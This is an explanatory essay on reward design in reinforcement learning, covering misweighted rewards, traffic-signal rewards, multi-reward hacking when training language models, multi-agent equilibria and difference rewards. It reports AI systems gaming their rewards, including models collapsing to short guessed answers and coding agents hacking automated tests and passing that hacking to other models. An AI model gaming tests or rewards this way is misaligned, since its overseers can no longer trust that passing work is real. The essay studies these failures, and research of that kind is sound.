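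In four of the five harmful cases, including the under-penalised lane changes, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have been much reassurance either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for each policy they checked, and found reward hacking in cases where it was clearly positive.

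### What the one-in-four figure measures

The same paper contains evidence against the conclusion that wrong weights are usually harmless. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training. With too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. The table lists this misweighting as one of the three harmless ones because larger networks did not make it worse.

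The traffic results contain a similar tension. For a benchmark of detectors of misbehaving policies, one author labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark covers a misweighting on each of two road layouts, and 7 of 10 policies on one layout and 9 of 12 on the other were labelled problematic. The main table has only two traffic misweightings and marks one of them, under-penalised acceleration, as harmless, so one of these sets presumably belongs to it. The labels compare policies with each other and leave out ambiguous cases, so they can't show how bad the policies were in absolute terms. But a proxy can produce poor policies at every network size without any decline as networks grow. The one-in-four figure therefore measures how often larger networks made things worse, and wrong weights may do harm more often than that.

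The comparison also depends on how the cases are classified. Pan and colleagues count ignoring political costs as a wrong measure, but leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If that case counts as a wrong weight instead, wrong weights are harmful in two of five cases and wrong measures in two of three. Reclassifying one case removes much of the contrast because there are so few cases.

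A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a common scale for comparing the two kinds of error. Halving a penalty may be a small mistake or a large one, depending on which policies are possible, and there is no equivalent of "half" for replacing commute time with average speed. Pan and colleagues tested only particular wrong weights. Varying each weight over a range would have shown how close the harmless ones were to a threshold like the one at 0.5 in the warehouse.

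There is still a reason to expect wrong measures to do more harm. Even an under-weighted term penalises the agent more as the damage grows. The average-speed proxy had no term that grew with the time a car spent waiting on the ramp, so the loss had no limit.

These experiments are multi-agent only in a loose sense. In one traffic layout, a single learned policy controls between one and four cars among 10 to 20 others. The other cars follow a fixed model of human driving, so they react to what happens in front of them but never learn. The merging example does depend on having many road users, because the policy raises the average by making a few of them worse off. But there is only one learner with one reward, so the experiments don't test learners that adapt to each other.

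### Weighted sums at traffic lights

Research on traffic signals deals more with weights specifically, because its designers commonly build rewards as weighted sums. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) models a network of junctions as a Markov game in which each junction's controller is an agent. The usual objective is to minimise travel time, but a vehicle's travel time is known only when its trip ends, after controllers at several junctions have acted. Designers therefore reward quantities they can measure after each action, such as queue length, waiting time, delay, speed, and how often the lights change. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes more recent rewards that combine six measures.

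In their survey, Wei and colleagues warn that small differences in the weights can lead to "dramatically different results", and that there is no principled way to choose them. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) gives the same warning and supports it with an experiment in which different mixtures of waiting time and queue length led to very different travel times. All four people who wrote the survey also worked on that experiment, so the two warnings are not independent evidence.

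Zheng and colleagues proposed to avoid the problem by using queue length alone. They argue that, at a simplified junction, minimising the queue is the same as minimising travel time. Suppose three cars wait 10, 20 and 30 seconds at a red light. If they all arrive together, the queue has three cars for 10 seconds, two for the next 10, and one for the last 10. Adding up the queue length second by second gives 30 + 20 + 10 = 60, which is also the total waiting time. For N vehicles, then,

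average travel time = (sum of queue lengths over time) / N + (road length) / (free-flow speed)

The last part is a constant that the signal can't change, so a controller can minimise average travel time by minimising the sum of the queues, a single term that needs no weight.

The argument assumes that future rewards count as much as present ones (γ = 1) and that the sum runs until the last vehicle has passed. It also assumes that each vehicle is either waiting or moving at full speed, which ignores the time lost in braking and accelerating. It covers only a single junction, so it leaves out queues that one junction causes at the next.

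Zheng and colleagues tested different rewards on a simulated junction with a steady flow of 550 vehicles per lane per hour, and tuned the weights of each combination by cross-validation. The travel times were:

| Reward based on | Average travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Queue length | 31.7 |
| Number of vehicles | 33.2 |
| Number of vehicles and queue length | 33.5 |
| Waiting time and queue length | 34.9 |
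| Waiting time | 37.3 |
| Delay and queue length | 40.0 |
| Delay | 105.6 |

Queue length alone did best, at 31.7 seconds, while the best mixture of delay and queue length took 40.0 seconds. The mixture should have been able to do at least as well, because a designer can set the weight on delay to zero and leave only queue length. Either the tuning did not try weights close enough to zero, or some of the differences come from how well the agents learned rather than from the rewards' optimal policies.

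Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on grids of 12 and 16 junctions and on a row of four, with a separate controller at each junction. On the row of four, a road in Los Angeles, their method gave an average travel time of 127 seconds, compared with 375 for an earlier reinforcement learning method with a weighted reward. But their method also gave the controllers simpler inputs, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone.

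### Later comparisons of traffic rewards

In later experiments, though, including queue length in the reward helped. *DQN Control Solution for KDD Cup 2021 City Brain Challenge* (2021), an entry in a competition on controlling many junctions, got better results by combining delay with queue length. The entry also included a reward for conditions downstream, which raises the separate question of how much a junction should count its neighbours' results. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) removed terms from a reward that penalised both waiting time and queues. Average delay rose by 10.3% without the waiting-time penalty, by 17.5% without the queue penalty, and by 175.5% without either, to 76.6 seconds per vehicle. A fixed timetable for the lights gave an average delay of 49.1 seconds.

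Those figures imply a delay of about 28 seconds with the full reward, 31 without the waiting-time penalty, and 33 without the queue penalty. Setting a weight to zero is about as large an error as a designer can make in a weight that should be positive. It did only modest harm here because long queues and long waits tend to occur together, so penalizing one also reduces the other. The harm from a wrong weight therefore depends on how much the policies found in training can improve one term without improving the others.

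In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) compared single-term rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated with three and a half months of sensor data. They trained ten agents on each reward and tested the best one on 100 scenarios at each of three levels of traffic. In the heaviest traffic, average waiting time was 14.3 seconds for a reward based on average speed and adjusted for demand, 16.2 for queue length, and 26.3 for stopped time.

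Average speed led Pan and colleagues' larger networks to strand cars on a ramp, yet it did best in Manchester. A likely reason is that few cars were on the ramp, whereas Manchester's side roads carry significant traffic, so a signal that kept those roads at red would soon have many stationary cars lowering its average. Whether a term measures the wrong thing therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the term itself.

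Cabrejas Egea and colleagues scored their agents on time spent stopped, so the stopped-time reward was the closest to the objective, yet it did much worse than the average-speed reward. The discount factor may partly explain this. With γ = 0.8, an agent has an effective horizon of about five decisions, and a decision to extend a green light lasts only 0.6 seconds. A reward that is right when summed over a whole episode can be a poor guide over such a short period.

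The learning algorithm also affects which reward looks best. Agand, Iskrov and Chen (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intelligent Traffic Signal Controls with Optimized CO2 emissions*, tested three rewards with three common algorithms. "Pressure" here means the difference between the number of vehicles on incoming and outgoing lanes. In one of their traffic mixes, before they applied any weights of their own, average travel times in seconds were:

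| Algorithm | Waiting time | Queue length (squared) | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 249.5 | 78.1 | 32.1 |
| A2C | 49.3 | 90.1 | 126.1 |
| SARSA | 29.8 | 32.5 | 40.2 |

Pressure was the best reward with DQN but the worst with A2C and SARSA, while waiting time was by far the worst with DQN and the best with the other two. Designers who each compared these rewards using a single algorithm could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

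To reduce emissions, Agand and colleagues gave heavy vehicles more weight, using a search to choose values of 3 for a truck, 2 for a bus and 1.05 for a light vehicle. They then changed the weights, setting the truck's to 2.8, 3.2 or 4.4. The reward based on queue length was the least robust to such changes, because it squares the weighted queue. If a queue consists only of trucks, raising their weight by 10% raises the squared penalty by 21%.

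Training adds noise, so a controller that doesn't learn gives a cleaner test of the weights. *Efficient MILP-based Urban Network Traffic Control in Mixed Autonomy* (2026) varies four weights, one at a time, in a controller that computes signal timings from a mathematical model of the traffic. The weight that discourages abrupt changes in signal timing gave the worst results near 0.1, with a delay of about 135 seconds per kilometre, and better results at much lower and much higher values. Unreliable training is therefore not the only cause of sensitivity to weights. A designer who tried 0.1 and then a slightly different value could also have been misled about whether to raise or lower the weight.

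The constants that scale a reward's terms also act as weights, and they are easy to overlook. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) describes a reward that combines waiting time, speed and fuel use, dividing each by a typical maximum before weighting it. The text gives the maximums for speed and fuel as 15 metres per second and 50 millilitres, but the formula uses 20 and 100. The formula's values reduce the influence of speed by a quarter and that of fuel by half, although the stated weights are the same. The formula also caps waiting time at 200 seconds, so longer waits add no further penalty.

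Most of this evidence comes from single junctions. Researchers who tested whole networks compared finished systems and did not vary one weight while several controllers learned together.

### When the fault lies in the sum

Research on language models in 2026 provides stronger evidence that a reward that sums reasonable terms can fail badly. After initial training, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, where the model is the policy and its answer to a question is the action. The reward may combine correctness with a preferred format, a short answer or a fast program.

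*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) defines the failure as a property of the combined reward, not of any of its parts. A combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that maximises it, some other policy has a lower combined return but a higher true return. This is narrower than Skalse and colleagues' hackability, because the reversal must involve a policy that maximises the proxy. In the warehouse example, a weight of 0.2 on safety meets the definition, but a weight of 0.9 does not.

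Li and colleagues explain the failure with a simple model. In it, a language model can either write a short guess, which always earns the reward for brevity but is never correct, or try to solve the problem, which takes a long answer and succeeds with probability ρ. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the guess earns 1 every time and the attempt earns ρ on average, so the guess earns more even at a success rate of 90%. They proved that training in this model ends with the guess, whatever the initial policy, for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. The result also holds if some answers are both short and correct, as long as brevity is the more reliable reward.

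Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values brevity as much as correctness, the guess is the better policy. If the designer values correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, the guess is hacking only when ρ·w_P is greater than w_A.

Lowering the weight on brevity can fix this for easy training questions while still leaving the weight too high for hard ones. With a weight of 0.5, for example, attempting the problem has the higher expected reward whenever the attempt succeeds more than half the time.

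The training algorithm can also cancel the designer's choice of weight. Li and colleagues mostly used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and measures how many standard deviations each one's reward is from the group's average. Suppose eight answers are all wrong and four of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1 and 0, so the short answers score one standard deviation above average and the long ones one below. A weight of 0.5 gives the same scores, so the size of the weight makes no difference on questions the model can't yet solve. In Li and colleagues' calculations, when attempts succeeded 20% of the time or less, the model ended up guessing even if the brevity weight was a thousandth of the correctness weight. When they succeeded 75% of the time or more, any brevity weight below the correctness weight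 was safe.

They then trained open models with between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. In one mathematics experiment, the extra reward was for answers of under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In another, it was for a negative final answer, a deliberately planted flaw, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the share of held-out problems that two Qwen models solved at least once in four attempts:

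| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 extra | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Extra reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both models ended up giving bare answers of about nine tokens with a guessed number. The 0.220 is the success rate of such guesses over four tries. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers was safe for the 4B model, but the 1.7B model collapsed. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and nearly all its answers eventually became negative at every weight, though later at the lower ones.

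Results in programming were similar. Adding a reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds reduced the share of problems solved by the 1.7B model from 0.325 to 0.096. The brevity reward did less harm to the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, whose single-attempt accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.708 when only correctness was rewarded. With the reward for negative answers, the largest model matched the correctness-only model for most of training, then fell to 0.044, so a check halfway through would not have detected the problem.

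The experiment with negative answers used a wrong term, because nobody wants an answer to be negative for its own sake. The experiments with brevity and speed are better evidence about weights, because many designers do want short answers and fast programs. With these terms weighted wrongly, the 4B model still lost about two-thirds of its score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that misweighting is the mild kind of error. The weights did so much harm because the model could easily satisfy one term completely while ignoring the other.

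In the last row of the table, Li and colleagues changed the form of the reward and not just its weights. A correct, short answer receives 1, a correct but long one receives 0.5, and a wrong one receives nothing. This shortened the 4B model's answers by 44% and lowered its score by about five percentage points. On the 1.7B model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as the weight on brevity varied sixteenfold, so the exact weight mattered little. The method requires one reward to take priority over the rest. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model least, but they acknowledge that this choice may not match what the designer wants.

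Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had described the same failure a month earlier in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They gave equal weights to rewards for correctness, format and length in mathematics problems. In five training steps, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because format and length together went from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. The outcome again depended on the model. Average accuracy over three sets of test problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training for one model, but rose from 8.5% to 15.9% for a much weaker one.

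Both groups trained a single learner, whose answers had no effect on anyone else's reward. Li and colleagues also assume in their proof that the chance of solving a problem, ρ, is fixed for each kind of behaviour. The proof therefore does not cover hard tasks that several agents must complete together, where each agent's chance of success depends on what the others have learned so far.

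## What changes when several agents learn at once?

A single agent trained on a proxy reward tries to maximize one function, its expected return. When several agents learn at once, each tries to maximize a different function, which shifts whenever another agent changes its policy. If the agents settle, they settle near a Nash equilibrium of the game that their proxy rewards define. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) points out that with only one agent, an equilibrium is an optimal policy. Several agents can settle on a joint policy far worse than the best available, even if the designer has every reward weight right.

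### Two robots in a hurry

Suppose that two warehouse robots share a floor, and each can hurry or yield. A robot that hurries gains 3 points of speed but adds 2 points of delay to each robot, itself included. The designer wants the highest total speed minus total delay. A point of delay matters as much as a point of speed, so the obvious proxy pays each robot its own speed minus its own delay, with a weight of 1 on delay:

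| Behaviour | Robot A's reward | Robot B's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hurries, B yields | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both hurry | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Whatever robot B does, robot A gains 1 point by hurrying, because it gains 3 points for speed and loses 2 to its own delay. The same is true of B, so both hurry and the total is −2 instead of 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the rewards add up to exactly what the designer wants. It arises because each robot's reward leaves out the 2 points of delay it causes the other.

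More training doesn't help, because a robot always gains 1 by switching from yielding to hurrying. As the robots learn, the number hurrying rises from 0 to 2, and the total falls by 1 with each switch. This is a potential game, meaning that a single function (here, the number of hurrying robots) tracks every agent's gain from changing its own behaviour. Learning increases this function, which lowers the designer's objective.

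If the designer sets the delay weight to w, hurrying changes a robot's own reward by 3 − 2w, so both robots yield once w is above 1.5. At w = 2, hurrying lowers both the robot's own reward and the total by 1. With n robots on the floor, hurrying changes the total by 3 − 2n, and a weight of n changes each robot's own reward by the same amount.

The best weight for two robots is therefore higher than the true one. A weight of 2 overstates how much the designer dislikes delay, which makes up for the delay that each robot would otherwise ignore. When a single robot chose among policies A, B and C, the true weight always led to the best policy. With two robots, the weights that work start at 1.5, so the true weight of 1 is too low.

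This correction fails when the number of robots changes. A robot alone on the floor delays only itself, so hurrying is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the designer. At a weight of 2, however, the robot scores −1 for hurrying, so it yields. No fixed weight works in both cases, because the lone robot needs a weight below 1.5 and the pair needs one above it. A weight tuned on a busy floor therefore depends on how many robots are usually there. The designer can instead vary the weight with the number of robots nearby, or make each robot share in the other's reward.

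### Collision penalties

Similar incentives appear in real reward functions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes simulated cars that each earn 1 for reaching their destination and lose 0.75 for every collision and 0.75 for going off the road. If a car can reach its destination only by hitting another car once, it gains 0.25 overall by doing so, but the other car loses 0.75, so the pair is 0.5 worse off. A car that can usually avoid crashing will seldom face this choice, but when it does, the weights favour the crash.

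*Imagined Potential Games* (2024), which presents a framework for simulating agents that move around each other, reports an example of this problem. In a single-file hallway, one agent has to back up to let another pass. Backing up lowers that agent's reward at every step and benefits only the other. When the collision penalty was too small, agents chose to collide, because that ended the episode and stopped the losses. When it was too large, they stayed farther from obstacles than necessary. The solution was to give an agent that had not crashed a reward of at least 0.01, so that agents no longer gained by ending the episode early.

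*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that agents in simulated crowds navigated best with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and worse with a heavier or a lighter one. The best setting for how the reward depends on speed varied with the scenario, and the paper concluded that it had to be found case by case.

Designers sometimes say explicitly that they tuned a reward for a certain number of agents. *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts two drones as colliding when they are less than 1.5 metres apart, but in training the penalty applied within 7 metres, a distance the designers tuned to get reasonable behaviour from up to 50 drones. This is good evidence that designers tune rewards for a particular range of group sizes, though it doesn't show how quickly performance declines outside that range.

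### When learning misses the better equilibrium

The two robots' game has only one equilibrium, and it is bad. Other games have a good equilibrium that learning tends to miss. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) study one such game, the stag hunt, in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. In the paper's example, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets −10 and the other gets 3.

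It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. If hunter B hunts the stag with probability p, hunter A expects a payoff of 4p − 10(1 − p) from hunting the stag and 3p + (1 − p) from hunting hares. The stag is therefore the better choice for A only if p is above 11/12, or about 92%.

Policy gradient, a standard learning method, gradually shifts each hunter's probabilities towards whichever action currently earns more reward. If both hunters start with a probability of hunting the stag below 11/12, both drift towards the hare. If the starting probabilities are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one hunter starts above 11/12 is 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%. Tang and colleagues proved that the chance of reaching the better equilibrium can't exceed this figure. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, the limit falls to about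 2%.

Tang and colleagues got better results in this game by training on different rewards, although nothing was wrong with the original ones. They drew the four payoffs at random, trained a pair of hunters on each altered game, and kept the pair that did best in the original game. They proved that with N random draws, the probability of finding the stag equilibrium is at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is over 99% for ten draws.

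For larger games, their method keeps the reward terms and randomises only the weights, then trains the best policies further on the original reward if necessary. In two grid-world games and the online game Agar.io, it found cooperative strategies that policy gradient on the original reward had missed. The method needs a trustworthy score for choosing among the results, and a designer with only a proxy doesn't have one.

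The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how far an equilibrium can fall short of the best outcome. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) defines it as the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the best possible outcome. In the stag hunt, which has rewards instead of costs, the worst equilibrium gives a total reward of 2 and the best outcome gives 8. But the measure takes the agents' rewards as given, so if the weights are wrong, a price of anarchy of 1, the ideal value, means only that the agents do as well as possible on the proxy.

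### Learners that never settle

Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) reports that more than seventy years of research have produced no learning rule that is practical to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every game. Proofs of convergence generally cover special classes, such as potential games and two-player zero-sum games. Even the rule that John Nash used in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist can cycle.

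*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) cites numerical studies in which chaotic behaviour was typical, and proves that for one small game no learning rule converges in a certain strict sense. Biggar and colleagues reply that this result depends on numerical coincidences in the game's payoffs. They describe rules that converge in almost all games, but show that computing even one step of these rules is intractable under standard assumptions. They conjecture that the same is true of every such rule.

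If the agents are cycling, the result of testing a weight depends on when training stops. A designer who compares delay weights of 2 and 1.8 may see a difference that comes from where each run stopped in the cycle, not from the weights. The two robots don't cycle because their game is a potential game, so ordinary learning methods reliably reach its equilibrium, which is the bad outcome.

### Hide-and-seek

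*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows how much behaviour can change while the reward stays the same. In this OpenAI experiment, two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Each episode had 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. At each later step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite.

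The hiders first learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes they were building shelters from boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in. Only 10 million episodes later, the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last development, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes, which they rode to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

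The designers had not rewarded any of these skills directly. Each team's new strategy changed which behaviour earned the other team a reward. A designer who had checked the reward after 200 million episodes would have seen stable play and would have had no reason to expect the seekers to ride boxes.

The hiders also found a way to avoid playing. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that when the designers did not penalise agents for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues likewise mention hiders that ran away while shielding themselves with boxes. These hiders met the stated goal of staying out of sight, but the designers had not required them to stay and play. The designers added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

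Escaping gains a hider at most 2 per step, the difference between being seen and being hidden, so a penalty of 10 at every step outside makes leaving pointless. If the penalty applied only once, leaving would be worthwhile for any hider that stayed hidden for more than five extra steps.

In a variant of the game, seekers earned 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders learned to use the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Hiders also lost 1 for coming too close to the walls after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, they learned the strategy in half the training time. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, they took twice as long, and learned to push the seekers with a long box so that they could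 stay near the centre. They adopted the strategy under all three settings.

OpenAI says in its summary of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment. Some of these exploits, such as riding boxes, were possible only because of how the simulator handled movement. A single agent could have found them too, but without hiders to reach, it would have had no reason to ride a box.

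### Manheim's five failure modes

David Manheim, one of the two people behind the four variants of Goodhart's law, later proposed a similar scheme for several agents. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. The two robots fit this definition, since each ends up with −1 when it could have had 0. The scheme has five categories:

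| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fleets in different regions each catch local fish, and together they collapse the population |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Research groups spend effort competing for grants instead of doing research |
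| Adversarial misalignment | An opponent seeks out situations that its victim models badly | A chess engine picks the openings that its opponent plays worst |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | False reviews distort a rating system |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the system that its victim runs on or relies on | An attacker changes the labels in another system's training data |

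Reward weights matter most in accidental steering and coordination failure. In one of Manheim's models of steering, each agent looks only at its own variable, and all the agents benefit from the sum of these variables until it passes a threshold. Suppose three fleets share a fishery that collapses if the total catch exceeds 10. If each catches 3, the total is 9 and all do well. If each catches 4, every fleet's own reward goes up, but the total is 12 and the fishery collapses. A heavier weight on the cost of fishing would reduce catches, but the right weight depends on how many other fleets there are, as it did for the robots.

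Steering can also happen without reward weights. Manheim gives the example of two Amazon pricing bots, each following a simple fixed formula, that raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one bot charges 1.3 times the other's price, and the other charges 0.99 times the first's, prices rise by about 29% each round. At that rate, a $50 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds.

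As an example of coordination failure, Manheim describes agents that bid for shares of a fixed resource and then need money to exploit it. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each. They get half the resource each whether they both bid 1 or both bid 5, but the higher bids leave them with 5 each instead of 9. A lower weight on winning the resource would reduce the bids. But Manheim argues that agents can overspend even when their goals are identical, and the stag hunters also fail with the correct rewards. Better weights therefore can't prevent every failure of this kind.

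In adversarial misalignment, the weights matter mainly because an opponent can exploit them. Manheim suggests that agents with simple reward functions are easier to manipulate, and a weighted sum is a simple reward function. A rival who knows the weights can work out which trade-offs the agent will accept. If the designer changes the weights, the rival can adapt to the new ones.

The other two modes depend little on the choice of weights. Giving review scores a lower weight would limit the damage from false reviews, but it would also discount honest ones. Goal co-option is a computer security problem, because an attacker who can rewrite the reward function can replace any weights the designer chose.

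Manheim supports the scheme with toy models and examples, most of them involving two parties, rather than experiments. The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain. In an earlier forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped that the list was complete and free of overlaps but was not sure of either. The post classed exploiting quirks in another agent's goal function as goal co-option, but the later paper moved it to the adversarial category.

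### Reward hacking that spreads between agents

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment with a failure that fits none of Manheim's categories neatly, because agents passed on bad behaviour without any opponent trying to mislead them. The agents were language models that write programs in teams and share code and plans. Developers often reward such models for passing automated tests, which is a proxy for solving the problem.

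Hu and colleagues trained four open models on hard programming tasks, using tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. All four learned to hack the tests. Hu and colleagues then showed passing programs from two of these models to 14 other models as examples and counted how often those 14 hacked the tests on new tasks.

When given ten examples from the source whose hacks spread more easily, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 hacked the tests in 85% of its programs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77%. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and below 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and most of the open models. A low rate does not always mean that a model is well behaved, because some models may have been unable to copy the method. On tasks where GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received feedback from the tests, it went on to hack the tests in up to about 30% of cases.

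The behaviour also spread through a shared memory and through plans written in ordinary language. A model that assigned tasks to the team could make the problem worse without hacking anything itself. Several such models gave the hacking agent more work than they had given the same agent before its faulty training.

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when a rare hack spreads. Suppose that each agent sees k earlier programs that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it copies a hack when exactly one of them contains it, and u the chance that it solves a task honestly when none of them does. From one agent to the next, the share of hacks among passing programs is multiplied by about

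R = k·θ / u

If k is 5, θ is 0.1 and u is 0.8, R is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. On harder tasks, where u might be 0.2, R is 2.5 and the hack spreads because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. In experiments on hard tasks, one kind of hack became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original source had left, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive.

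Hu and colleagues did not train the receiving models during the experiment, so those models did not pick up the behaviour from their own rewards. A designer could therefore give every agent but one a sound reward and still end up with a team that hacks its tests. However, the original fault was an unreliable measure rather than a wrong weight, and the source models had also trained on documents about the testing environment. Source models that lacked either the document training or the reinforcement learning passed on almost nothing. The experiment also did not test what happens when a whole team learns together.

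All of the coders hacked less often when they reviewed their own code, though most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewer models blocked most of the hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions.

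## Does it matter which agent receives the reward?

When several agents help bring about an event, the designer must decide which of them to reward, as well as how large the reward should be. The choice of which agents to reward is called credit allocation. Suppose that one warehouse robot carries a crate to a doorway, a second takes it on to a truck, and the designer gives 6 points for each crate loaded. The designer can give all 6 to the second robot or 3 to each. The total is the same, but under the first scheme the first robot gets no reward to reinforce its half of the work. Raising the bonus to 60 wouldn't help, because the first robot would still get none of it.

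### Difference rewards

One general solution is to pay each agent for the difference it makes to the group. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, define such a reward for agent i as

D_i = G(what all the agents did) − G(the same, but with agent i absent or taking a default action)

Here G is the value to the group. They called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Today it is usually called the difference reward.

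The two hurrying robots, which each gain 3 points of speed but add 2 points of delay to both, show how it works. With yielding as the default action, robot A's rewards are:

| Robot A | Robot B | Group total (team reward) | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | 0 | 0 |
| Yields | Hurries | −1 | 0 |
| Hurries | Yields | −1 | −1 |
| Hurries | Hurries | −2 | −1 |

Robot A now loses 1 by hurrying, whatever B does, so both robots yield and the group gets its best total. A robot alone on the floor still earns 1 for hurrying, so difference rewards work in both situations, unlike any fixed weight on delay.

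This works because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's action changes D_i and G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer point out that rewards can lack this property even if they add up to the group's total, as the robots' original rewards did. In one of their examples, six drivers each choose their own lowest-cost route, and a new link road raises every driver's cost from 83 to 92. In their simulated data networks, costs were up to 32% higher when each router chose its own lowest-cost path than when routers learned from difference rewards.

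A team reward also aligns the agents, but it is a noisier signal. In the table, robot A gets a team reward of −1 whether it alone hurries or B alone hurries. Its difference reward is always −1 for hurrying and 0 for yielding.

The noise gets worse in larger teams. With 101 robots that each hurry at random half the time, one robot's choice changes the total by 199, but the choices of the other 100 make the total vary with a standard deviation of 995. A robot rewarded with the total would need to try each action about 200 times for its own effect to reach two standard errors, while a robot given a difference reward needs to try each only once.

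Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared these rewards in a simulation where 168 agents each chose one night of the week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. With a team reward, the agents took 6,500 weeks to reach the best outcome, more than 30 times as long as with difference rewards. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with difference rewards.

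A third scheme divided each night's value equally among its visitors, and it did worst. A seventh visitor lowers a night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so that visitor's difference reward is about −0.03, but its equal share is 0.31. Agents therefore kept joining nights that were already too full, and ended up spread evenly across the week at about 24 a night. In a typical run, the group's weekly reward after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with equal division, 6.01 with the team reward and 13.05 with difference rewards. With difference rewards, six nights had six visitors each and the other 132 agents all went on the seventh night.

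### What difference rewards require

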